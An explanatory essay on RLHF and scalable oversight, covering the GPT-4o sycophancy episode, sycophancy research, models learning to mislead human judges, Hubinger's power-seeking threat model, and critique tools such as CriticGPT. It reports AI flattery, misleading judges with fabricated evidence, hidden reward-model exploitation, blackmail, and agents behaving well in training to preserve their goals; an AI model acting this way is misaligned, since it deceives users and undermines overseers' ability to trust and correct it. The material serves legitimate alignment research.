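Human feedback doesn't fully explain GPT-4's good sense. In his 2022 essay on OpenAI's approach, Jan Leike observed that a few years earlier, training agents from scratch in games had seemed the most likely route to very capable AI. Such agents would know little about people, so designers would have to teach them what people care about as well as give them a suitable objective. Language models, he wrote, come "preloaded" with much of humanity's knowledge, including detailed knowledge of human preferences.

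The knowledge comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. That text includes advice columns, court rulings, apologies and novels, and predicting it well requires some grasp of what upsets people and what they forgive. Pretraining doesn't make a model use this knowledge to help anyone, which is why GPT-3 so often ignored instructions.

A little feedback can change this quickly if the desired behavior is already fairly likely. In the idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies the odds of one answer relative to another by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in reward and β is the weight of the KL penalty. Suppose a model gives a helpful answer 1% of the time, the helpful answer scores 0.7 higher than the alternatives, and β is 0.1. The odds rise by a factor of e⁷, or about 1,100, so the model now helps about 92% of the time. If it had started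 with a one-in-a-trillion chance of helping, the same feedback would have raised that chance only to about one in a billion.

The contractors also supplied little information. A complete ranking of nine answers carries at most log₂(9!), or about 18.5 bits. Even if all 33,207 of InstructGPT's rankings had covered nine answers, they would have held about 613,000 bits, or 77 kilobytes, less than many digital photographs. The contractors' written answers added more, but GPT-3 had learned from hundreds of gigabytes of text. The rankings could help select and refine behavior, but they held too little information to describe human life.

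In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter language model from Meta, to imitate just 1,000 carefully chosen answers, without reinforcement learning or preference comparisons. Most examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote about 200 themselves. People judged LIMA's answers at least as good as those of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, 65% of the time, and at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people.

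The LIMA result is good evidence that a model can learn to act like an assistant from very few examples, but weaker evidence that feedback adds little else. Judges preferred GPT-4's answers to LIMA's 57% of the time, though GPT-4 was also a stronger model to begin with. LIMA responded safely to only 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent, so 1,000 examples did not make it reliable. The training also still depended on human judgment, because people had chosen or written each example to show what a good answer looks like.

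More recent evidence also suggests that later training often brings out behavior a model has already learned. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that relatively small amounts of reinforcement learning mostly bring out a persona that already exists in the pretrained model. In one experiment, he and colleagues trained a model on documents describing an AI that does whatever reward models score highly. They then trained it to show some of that AI's habits, and it picked up the others without further training.

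Anthropic's 2026 work on blackmail fits this pattern. Kutasov and colleagues nearly eliminated the misbehavior with a small set of examples in which an AI gave people ethical advice. That would be surprising if the model had been learning ethics from scratch. But Lindsey later warned that such training often changes behavior only in narrow contexts, so it may not always work this well. A model trained to show one character in one setting may still show others elsewhere.

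Feedback can also suppress an ability a model had before. The writer Gwern Branwen spent about a year asking ChatGPT every week for a poem that didn't rhyme, and the poems nearly always rhymed. ChatGPT could identify the rhyming words when he complained, but it kept rhyming. An older OpenAI model without the same training wrote a clumsy, unrhymed poem about pizza from a prompt that made ChatGPT rhyme throughout. OpenAI doesn't seem to have intended this. The fault is trivial, but it shows that a model can interpret a request correctly and still fail to carry it out, even after training meant to make it follow instructions better.

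### Hubinger's case that the hard part lies ahead

Hubinger thought that most language models of late 2025 were "pretty well aligned." He rated one of them highly even by the idealized standard of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), saying that if he had to choose between the CEV of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, and that of a typical person, he would probably pick Claude's. Nobody can check that judgment. He remained very worried about future models.

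His reason was that the training so far had mostly been of the easier kind. In early 2024 he had listed three ways in which training might produce dangerous goals, with his estimate of the chance that each would be catastrophic:

| Source of the problem | Estimate in early 2024 | View in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone produces a misaligned model | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned persona | 10–15% | Already happening, but in forms that are easy to detect |
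| Reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks creates an agent that seeks power | 20–25% | Hardly encountered yet, and still the most worrying |

These are personal estimates, based on which personas training would reward. A weak model can imitate a villainous AI from fiction, but people can easily spot this. It can also try to act as a real superintelligence would, but it does this badly, so training gives that persona little reward. As models improve, the superintelligent persona should perform better, and training should favor it. Some versions of it would be good and others bad, and the bad ones might be much better at hiding it.

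Training on long tasks could even create goals that were not in the pretrained model at all. To train an AI chief executive, for instance, engineers would reward it for making money over months or years. Gathering resources, gaining influence and avoiding replacement would all help it do that. An agent with its own long-term goals would also have a reason to behave well during training, to keep anyone from changing them. If Hubinger is right, the ease of training GPT-4 is little evidence about this case, because the feedback there mostly selected among behaviors that people had already written about. His 2025 claim that misaligned personas were easy to detect is also less reassuring given the attempts at concealment that Lindsey described a year later.

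Hubinger's use of "outer alignment" shows how far the subject had moved. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Barnett had used the term for the problem of stating precisely what people want, whereas Hubinger used it for the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. Hubinger thought that people could still understand what models were doing by reading the record of their work, though they sometimes needed another model's help because the record was so long. Once the work itself is too complex for people to follow, they can no longer be sure whether an answer was good, so their judgments are no longer a reliable basis for training.

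## Models that learn to please or mislead their judges

Judges can go wrong even when they can follow a model's work. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, probably in part because OpenAI had trained it on users' approval. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what its judge wants to hear instead of what is true or useful. A model can also make a wrong answer convincing enough to mislead a judge who has no stake in it. RLHF can encourage both behaviors because it rewards whatever judges approve of.

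### The GPT-4o update

In a short notice about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model's replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous." In a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it added that the model had validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the model also endorsed harmful statements.

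OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that users' ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, because they sometimes favor agreeable answers.

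Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but small effects can add up. Suppose the old mix of signals scored an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes cut that lead by 0.4. With any one change, the honest reply still wins by 0.6. With all three, the flattering reply wins by 0.2. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI gave none.)

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experts chat with the model, and tried it on a small number of users. The automated test results were generally good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some experts said that it "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone, but none of them named sycophancy as the problem. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and OpenAI's own Model Spec discourages it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the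 experts' concerns and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which partly measured what the new signal rewarded. Ziegler and colleagues had warned in 2019 about evaluating a model with the people whose feedback trained it, and here both groups were ChatGPT users giving quick reactions.

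The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model reads before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that signal contributed to the problem.

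### Why agreeable answers win

Two years earlier, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Even a hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer lowered one model's accuracy by as much as 27%.

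To test whether human judgments encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness data Anthropic had collected for its 2022 assistant. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of replies in terms of 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and fitted a statistical model to predict which reply people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. People also tended to prefer the more truthful reply, and no feature changed a reply's chances of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

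Training can magnify a small preference for agreement. If agreeing with the user raises a reply's chance of being preferred from 50% to 56%, the reward model learns a reward gap of log(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. In the idealized version of RLHF with a KL weight of 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^2.4, or about 11. A model that agreed with users half the time would then agree 92% of the time, unless truthfulness or another factor offset the effect.

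Sharma and colleagues also wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception. For each prompt, they generated 4,096 replies that agreed with the user and used a reward model to pick the best, which made the falsehoods unusually persuasive. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored these replies above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. That figure overstates the problem, because the reward model may partly have been rewarding detail. When the correction explained the mistake, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time.

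Similarly, crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so the falsehoods weren't flattering them. On the hard cases, they seem to have reached the limit of what they could judge.

Stronger optimization didn't always make sycophancy worse. When the researchers used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. But two kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human preferences can't have been the only cause.

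Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, looked for the other causes by testing 13 versions of openly available models from different stages of training. They found two behaviors with different origins. Models that had only learned to predict text already leaned toward an answer someone in the prompt had suggested, and leaned further when the prompt attributed it to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. When the user objected without offering a reason, those models mostly kept their answers, while every version with later training gave up correct answers more often. The finished models dropped more than half of the answers they held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly.

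Preference training doesn't always make caving worse. In the Tülu 3 family of models, caving was most common after the model had learned to imitate example answers, and preference training then reduced it. In the OLMo 2 family, caving rose at every stage of training. The main experiments used fairly small models that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, so the percentages may not apply to the assistants people use now.

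Results from different studies are also hard to compare. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) counted five ways of measuring sycophancy and noted that the research didn't test how people perceive the answers. A model that changes its answer after an objection may seem servile to one user and open-minded to another.

### Convincing errors

A hypothetical judge gives 1 point for each answer she approves. She approves every correct answer, no obvious errors, and 30% of convincing errors. A model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. If its 40 errors are obvious, it earns 60 points. If training makes all of them convincing, it earns 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 72 points without getting any more questions right. The reward for correcting an error also shrinks, from 1 point to 0.7, because a convincing error already earns 0.3 on average.

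A more careful judge who approved only 10% of convincing errors would still give the model 64 points, so the model would still gain by disguising its errors. Changing the scoring might help more. If the judge deducts a point for each error she catches and gives 0 for "I don't know," a convincing error earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, and the model scores higher by saying "I don't know." This works only while she catches more than half of the convincing errors.

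Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using human judges and tasks with known answers. In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Judges could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and judges had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it on their own test cases. The judges were 35 people hired online, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, and 10 college students who knew the programming language. They earned more for correct verdicts.

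For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on careful judgments of similar answers and one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because judges in a trial run had checked programs with only a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Judges' verdicts that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong answers that judges approved, before and after |
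|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of answers judges approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the models were barely more accurate. In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. They kept up their effort, using the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. For the reading task, the trained model made up more plausible evidence, such as economic statistics, and stopped contradicting itself. Its programs became harder to read, and even incorrect ones often passed every test the judges wrote.

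These results are in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. They fixed the problems in one experiment, reran it and found no evidence for the original claim. They don't deny that rewarding approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, but the original study is now weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF teaches models to do so. It is better evidence about people, because real judges did approve the wrong answers, regardless of how the model was trained.

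### Which problems better labeling can fix

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sorted the method's problems into two groups. They called a problem tractable if better practice could deal with it, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. They admitted that the line is soft. These are the problems most relevant to judges:

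| Problem | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Judges have harmful biases | Tractable | Developers can choose and train judges better |
| Judges lack time, attention or care | Tractable | Better working conditions and quality checks help |
| Judges can't see everything relevant | Tractable | Developers can show them more |
| The task is too hard to evaluate | Fundamental | Human ability is limited |
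| A model can mislead the judges | Fundamental | People are fallible, especially when training exploits their mistakes |
| Good feedback is expensive | Fundamental | Better and more varied examples take more effort |

OpenAI's 2017 robot hand, which only appeared to grasp an object, supports the third row, because drawing lines in the scene was enough to fix the problem. The GPT-4o episode fits the first row less well. The problem was tractable in the sense that OpenAI removed the flattery within days, but a company can't select or train the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week. It can only give their ratings less weight or check them against something else.

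The study by Wen and colleagues makes it hard to tell whether judges failed because they were short of time or because the model misled them. In the same three minutes, judges caught many more errors before training than after it. More time would probably still have helped, since people without a time limit had established the correct answers to the reading questions, and this makes the failure look tractable. But a developer who responds by giving judges unlimited time then faces the problem in the last row of the table.

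*Attention Limited Reward Learning* raises a more serious difficulty for the second row. When judges split almost evenly between two answers, a reward model treats the answers as nearly equal, but Xing (2026) pointed out that one may be much better in a way that few judges notice. In his model, the log-odds of choosing the better answer are d + a·Δ, where Δ is the difference a fully attentive judge would see, a is the judge's level of attention to that difference, and d is the effect of habits such as preferring a familiar format. If d is zero, a large difference of 2 with attention of 0.1 gives log-odds of 0.2, and so does a small difference of 0.2 with attention of 1. Judges pick the better answer 55% of the time in both cases, so no number of votes can distinguish the two.

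Collecting more labels is also a poor substitute for attention. The minimum number of labels needed to tell which answer is better grows with the inverse square of a, the judges' attention to the difference, so halving a quadruples that number. If judges ignore the difference entirely, no number of labels is enough.

Carelessness averages out when it affects every comparison equally, but if judges make more mistakes on some pairs than on others, a reward model can learn the wrong ranking even though most judges are right about each pair. Suppose A is the best of three answers, B is second and C is worst. Judges prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time, perhaps because B mentions the fact that C gets wrong. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best-fitting scores are about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C, so training would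 favor B over A.

Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 32 models. By his measure, 4.2% of the pattern in the votes was inconsistent with any single set of scores, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance. The excess is small and could also arise because different people voted on different prompts. A separate experiment suggests that recording response times could help. When 25 people compared the angles of bars on a screen, they took an average of 2.2 seconds when the two were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times therefore gave information about the size of the difference that was almost entirely missing from the choices. Labeling companies could record response times cheaply, though judging an essay is a very different task.

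Inattention is therefore tractable in principle, but only if developers know which comparisons need more attention, and the votes don't tell them.

### Judges facing a skilled persuader

Recent persuasion experiments show how little people may notice. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed British policy questions by text with an AI or a person who was trying to change their minds. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and researched them for about eight hours. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point agreement scale. In another experiment, the AI increased charity donations, relative to a neutral conversation, by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

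The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practiced against it, though both still moved opinions by nearly 10 points. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people thought they had been lied to (correlation of 0.05).

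This finding should concern anyone who asks judges to rate long, dense answers, and limiting the length or pace of answers might help. But it doesn't show that judges can't evaluate such answers. The participants were forming opinions, not checking answers for errors, and changing one's mind about a policy isn't a mistake. They also heard only one side. And because the researchers told the AI to persuade, the results don't show that RLHF by itself produces persuasive models.

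The AI's influence mostly faded, dropping from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months later. This is less reassuring for RLHF than for politics, because a label records what the judge thought just after reading the answer, and the reward model still trains on that label after the judge has changed her mind.

### Better labelers, targeted data and audits

Developers can reply that they have already reduced these problems. OpenAI's trained labelers of 2020 gave low marks to simple copying of Reddit posts, which the labelers of 2019 had favored. Sharma and colleagues got Claude 2's reward model to select more truthful replies without any new labels, by adding a request for truthful answers to the start of the text it scored. Wen and colleagues found that models trained on actual correctness misled judges much less often, so the problem comes from the reward, not from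 reinforcement learning itself. The problem also varies between model families. Yao and colleagues found that, in conversation, most of the finished models they tested gave up even their firmest answers when a user suggested another one, but Qwen2.5 did so only about a quarter of the time.

This reply is persuasive about flattery, which people can recognize once they look for it. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to block a release over a model's behavior even when users like it, but it gave no measurements of how well these steps worked. The reply is weaker for errors that labelers can't detect. More data from the same labelers would contain the same mistakes, so researchers have also tried to give judges better tools.

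Another approach is to audit a finished model for hidden faults instead of rating its answers one by one. In 2025, Anthropic had four teams investigate a model that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a public version in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* so that others could test their own methods on it.

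Planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise by accident. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It separated good programs from bad ones almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. But it did little better than guessing on the team's own model, which had learned to write misleading programs without anyone intending it.

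## Book summaries, web evidence and critiques as aids to judges

In 2021 and 2022, OpenAI researchers built three prototype tools to help judges find more errors in a model's work. One gave judges summaries of a book's parts, another quotations from web pages, and the third written criticisms of an answer. Language models supplied all of this help, and they also make mistakes.

### Summaries of summaries

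OpenAI's labelers needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book, so training a model by having them compare summaries of whole books would have been very slow. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, avoided most of this reading by splitting each book into short passages. A single model, a version of GPT-3, summarized each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until only one summary was left. Its input also included summaries of earlier parts of the book for context. Labelers trained it in much the same way as the earlier Reddit summarizer.

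*Romeo and Juliet* has 25,433 words and is summarized in three levels. The table takes its word counts from Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, and the averages are calculated from those counts.

| Level | Source text for one summary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | About 350 words of the play | 72 summaries, 5,809 words in total |
| Groups of summaries | About 830 words of passage summaries | 7 summaries, 692 words in total |
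| Whole play | All 692 words from the level below | 1 summary, 116 words |

A judge comparing two candidate summaries of the whole play would read about 920 words instead of more than 25,000. Books in the project averaged about 200 passages and usually needed four levels of summaries.

In OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), researchers tested the method on 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, roughly the average for human-written ones, and another 15% or so scored 5. Most of the model's summaries were much worse than what people wrote, and many read like lists of events.

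Ratings for whole books were lower than ratings at any single level, because mistakes accumulate. If a model kept 90% of the important points at each of four levels, about 66% (0.9⁴) would reach the final summary.

Splitting the book also causes errors. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The model had only that passage and reported a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter shows that it was an invitation to dance. Themes that build up slowly are even harder to capture. Suppose a novel shows a wife's growing resentment through one small remark in each chapter. No single remark is important enough for a chapter summary, so the resentment is also missing from the book summary built from those chapter summaries. This can happen even if judges always choose the best available summary. Mystery novels have a similar problem, because a detail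 may not seem important until the end.

Judges at the higher levels had little protection against such errors. They were told to compare a summary only with the text it was made from, so they would have marked the marriage proposal as accurate if a lower summary contained it. People had trained the model on passages, but they didn't normally check the particular summaries a higher-level judge relied on. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let judges and models consult the book, but their models could read only a few pages at a time.

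Anyone who doubts a claim in the final summary can trace it down through the levels of summaries to the original passage. This helps readers find false claims, but it is much less useful for noticing what is missing.

The project also helped settle whether labelers' time is better spent comparing summaries or writing good ones for the model to imitate, a question left over from the 2020 work on Reddit posts. On single passages, a model trained on 10,000 written summaries plus 10,000 comparisons was clearly better than one trained on 20,000 written summaries. Comparisons were also about three times as fast to collect.

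### Quotations from the web

A judge who reads a plausible answer to a factual question often can't tell whether it is true without doing research. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) had the model do that research and show its evidence. They gave a version of GPT-3 a text-only browser in which it could search with Bing, follow links, scroll and quote from a page. The software saved a quotation only if the words appeared on the page, so the model couldn't make one up. After browsing, the model wrote an answer based on its saved quotations, and judges saw both. The judges could then check whether trustworthy sources supported a claim, instead of having to find out for themselves whether it was true.

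Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five," a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and used a reward model to pick one. Judges preferred its answers to those of people who had used the same browser 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time.

These figures show that the answers were good, but not that quotations made the judges more accurate. In the first comparison, both answers came with quotations. For the second, the researchers removed the quotations, because Reddit answers rarely cite sources, and hired new contractors with minimal instructions. To test the effect directly, they could have given judges answers containing known errors, with and without quotations.

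Real quotations can still mislead. Suppose a search finds ten studies of a diet, and two report a benefit. An answer that quotes only those two will pass the judge's check, since the quotations are real and support the claim. The judge could find the other eight only by repeating the search, which the quotations were supposed to make unnecessary. Nakano and colleagues warned that their training encouraged models to choose whichever evidence labelers would find convincing. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which tended to accept whatever a question assumed. When asked whether wishing for something brings success, for example, it wrongly answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

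The WebGPT paper also warned that citations could make wrong answers look more authoritative. A more capable model with fuller access to the web could create its own evidence by editing Wikipedia. WebGPT could only search and follow existing links, so this wasn't a practical risk at the time.

The design's weakness is that the model being judged also chooses the evidence. The researchers suggested training models to look for evidence on both sides of a question, as in debate.

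### Critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to find flaws in answers, including its own. Labelers read a text and a short summary of one aspect of it, such as a story's setting, then listed every flaw they could find in the summary. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight criticisms written by the model, which they could accept, edit or ignore. For example, if a summary said a story was set in a medieval kingdom, a criticism might point out that the kingdom was in the video game Minecraft.

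Labelers with this help found about 50% more flaws. On summaries written by the model, they found at least one flaw 78% of the time, compared with 54% for labelers working alone, and they rated the summaries lower, at an average of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. The increase was largest for minor flaws, but the number of serious flaws they found also rose.

Longer lists of flaws aren't necessarily better, because labelers might have accepted criticisms that were wrong. The researchers therefore asked some labelers to write summaries that each contained a well-hidden flaw. Other labelers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with the model's help. The people who had written the summaries then checked all the criticisms and considered 71% of those from assisted labelers valid, compared with 73% of those from unassisted labelers, so the help had not made the criticisms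 noticeably less reliable.

The planted flaws made this a better check on the assistant than either earlier project had, because someone knew in advance what was wrong with each summary. Even with assistance, labelers missed the flaw more than half the time, although the task takes people only about ten minutes and they understand it well.

### Flaws a model detects but does not state

The model could also estimate the probability that an answer was flawed, without naming a flaw. Saunders and colleagues tested whether its criticisms conveyed everything behind those estimates. They had the model write two answers to the same question, then chose between them in two ways. The first method took the answer that the model rated as less likely to be flawed. In the second, the model criticized both answers, people rated how valid and serious the criticisms were, and the researchers took the answer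 that fared better. If the first method selects better answers, the model has information about quality that its criticisms leave out.

For summaries, the estimates selected better answers than the criticisms did, by about the same margin in small and large models. Results were mixed on four tasks whose answers a program could check. The estimates did better on a logic problem, but the criticisms did better on addition and reading questions. As models grew, the criticisms seemed to improve relative to the estimates on most of these tasks, though not on the reading questions. The researchers thought the gap would generally be harder to close on difficult, realistic tasks.

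This gap between detecting and stating matters because judges can act only on flaws that they notice or that someone points out. Suppose judges working alone would approve 100 flawed answers. A model detects that 80 of them are flawed but can write convincing criticisms of only 60 of those. Judges who use the criticisms will reject those 60 and approve the other 40, including 20 that the model had detected. The criticisms have improved the labels, so reinforcement learning will produce fewer answers like the 60, but it will also produce more like the 40, whose flaws nobody explained.

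Engineers could use the model's estimates of whether an answer is flawed directly as the reward, but they would have to take those estimates on trust. A person can check a written critique that a summary gets the setting wrong by looking at the story, but a 90% probability of a flaw doesn't tell them what to look for. The estimates can also repeat people's mistakes, because they come from training on people's labels. Saunders and colleagues gave the example of a common security hole that nobody has discovered. A model can't learn from human labels to mark such code as flawed, but it might still describe the hole well enough for an expert to confirm it.

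The gap may not come entirely from knowledge of specific flaws. The model might rate an answer low because it recognizes the writing style of a labeler whose work is often poor. Some sound judgments are also hard to put into words. Most people can tell a cat from a dog but would struggle to explain how. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) described the gap as particularly important when a model tries to mislead its supervisors, but the experiments didn't test whether models withheld anything on purpose. OpenAI nevertheless made this kind of assistance a central part of its alignment strategy.

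### CriticGPT and invented bugs

Two years later, OpenAI applied the idea to computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that pointed to parts of a program and explained what was wrong with them. It was trained with RLHF, whereas the 2022 critic was trained to imitate human criticisms.

Training a critic this way is difficult because people who can't find the bugs in a program can't easily tell which criticism of it is best. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe them. The same contractors, who knew where the bugs were, then compared several criticisms of the altered code. Critics trained without any inserted bugs did much worse.

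CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. They wrote fewer comments than the model and sometimes didn't know the software library involved. McAleese and colleagues thought some people could surely beat the models, but the reviewers were the contractors OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

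The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, and made trivial complaints, much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more of these false alarms. The researchers could adjust the balance by generating many critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

(reward model's score) + b × (number of problems listed).

Suppose one critique lists three problems and scores 2.0, while another lists six and scores 1.4. Each problem adds b to the total. At b = 0.1 the totals are 2.3 and 2.0, so the shorter critique wins, but at b = 0.3 they are 2.9 and 3.2, and the longer one wins. Nobody knew which setting would produce the best training data, because testing each one would have meant repeating the whole labeling process.

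*Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that trainers sometimes labeled answers wrongly after reading about a bug that CriticGPT had invented. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them, which reduced the problem. Their reviews were more thorough than those of people working alone and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own.

The tests covered inserted bugs, which were harder to spot but artificial, and natural bugs that a human contractor had already found in ChatGPT's code. For scalable oversight, the most important bugs are natural ones that people miss, and neither set was designed to contain them.

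In another experiment, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless," most of which had nothing to do with code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the criticism in view, and in 24% of these cases lowered the rating substantially. Second contractors who reviewed "flawless" answers without a criticism gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. CriticGPT probably found many errors that people had missed, but the comparison doesn't show how many, because no one had an answer key and some contractors may have believed a false criticism.

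The researchers assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training data, and so to a better model, but testing this was too expensive. They acknowledged that critics could remove some human biases but add new ones, which could make the training data worse.

### Code reviewers and graders in 2025 and 2026

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a descendant of this work, a code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of Codex, its model for programming. Unlike CriticGPT, which was given only a short piece of code, this reviewer can read the whole project and run programs. It examines every code change proposed inside OpenAI, and in October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company.

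The researchers chose to let it miss some bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because engineers ignore a reviewer that wastes their time. They wanted comments with the highest expected value:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

For example, suppose a bug would take ten hours to deal with later, checking the comment takes half an hour, and a false alarm wastes another hour. A comment with a 50% chance of being right saves an average of 5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 4 hours. At 10%, the average is 1 − 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 hours, so the reviewer should leave the comment out. A comment about a typo that saves six minutes isn't worth making even if it is certain to be right.

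Models that grade code during training should catch as many mistakes as possible. False alarms matter less than in ordinary code review because no engineer has to read them. These models can also use information about the task that an ordinary reviewer wouldn't have. Trębacz and colleagues advised against using the same model setting for grading and review. A programming model trained too hard to satisfy an oversensitive grader might learn to write overcautious code that annoys the people who use it.

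The engineers who wrote the code are the main check on the reviewer. They change their code after 52.7% of its comments, and over 80% of the reactions they leave are positive. These are useful signs, but an engineer may make a harmless change to be safe, or ignore a comment that was right. Trębacz, in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, said that even very experienced engineers hired to evaluate the comments found it hard to tell which were correct when the code wasn't their own. Several times, a comment on her own code looked wrong to her until she had studied the problem for an hour. She also reported that people were starting to treat a clean review as proof that code was safe.

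The same underlying model also writes code and reviews it, so it could miss its own typical mistakes or learn to write code that its reviewer doesn't question. OpenAI has no direct way to measure this, so it compares the reviewer's comments on code by Codex with its comments on code by people. Code was changed after 46% of comments on code written entirely by Codex and 53% of comments on human code. Trębacz and colleagues concluded that the reviewer remained similarly effective on both, but when they gave it less computation, its ability to find known bugs fell faster on Codex's code. A drop in the number of useful comments would also be ambiguous, because it could mean that Codex wrote better code or that its bugs were harder for the reviewer to find.

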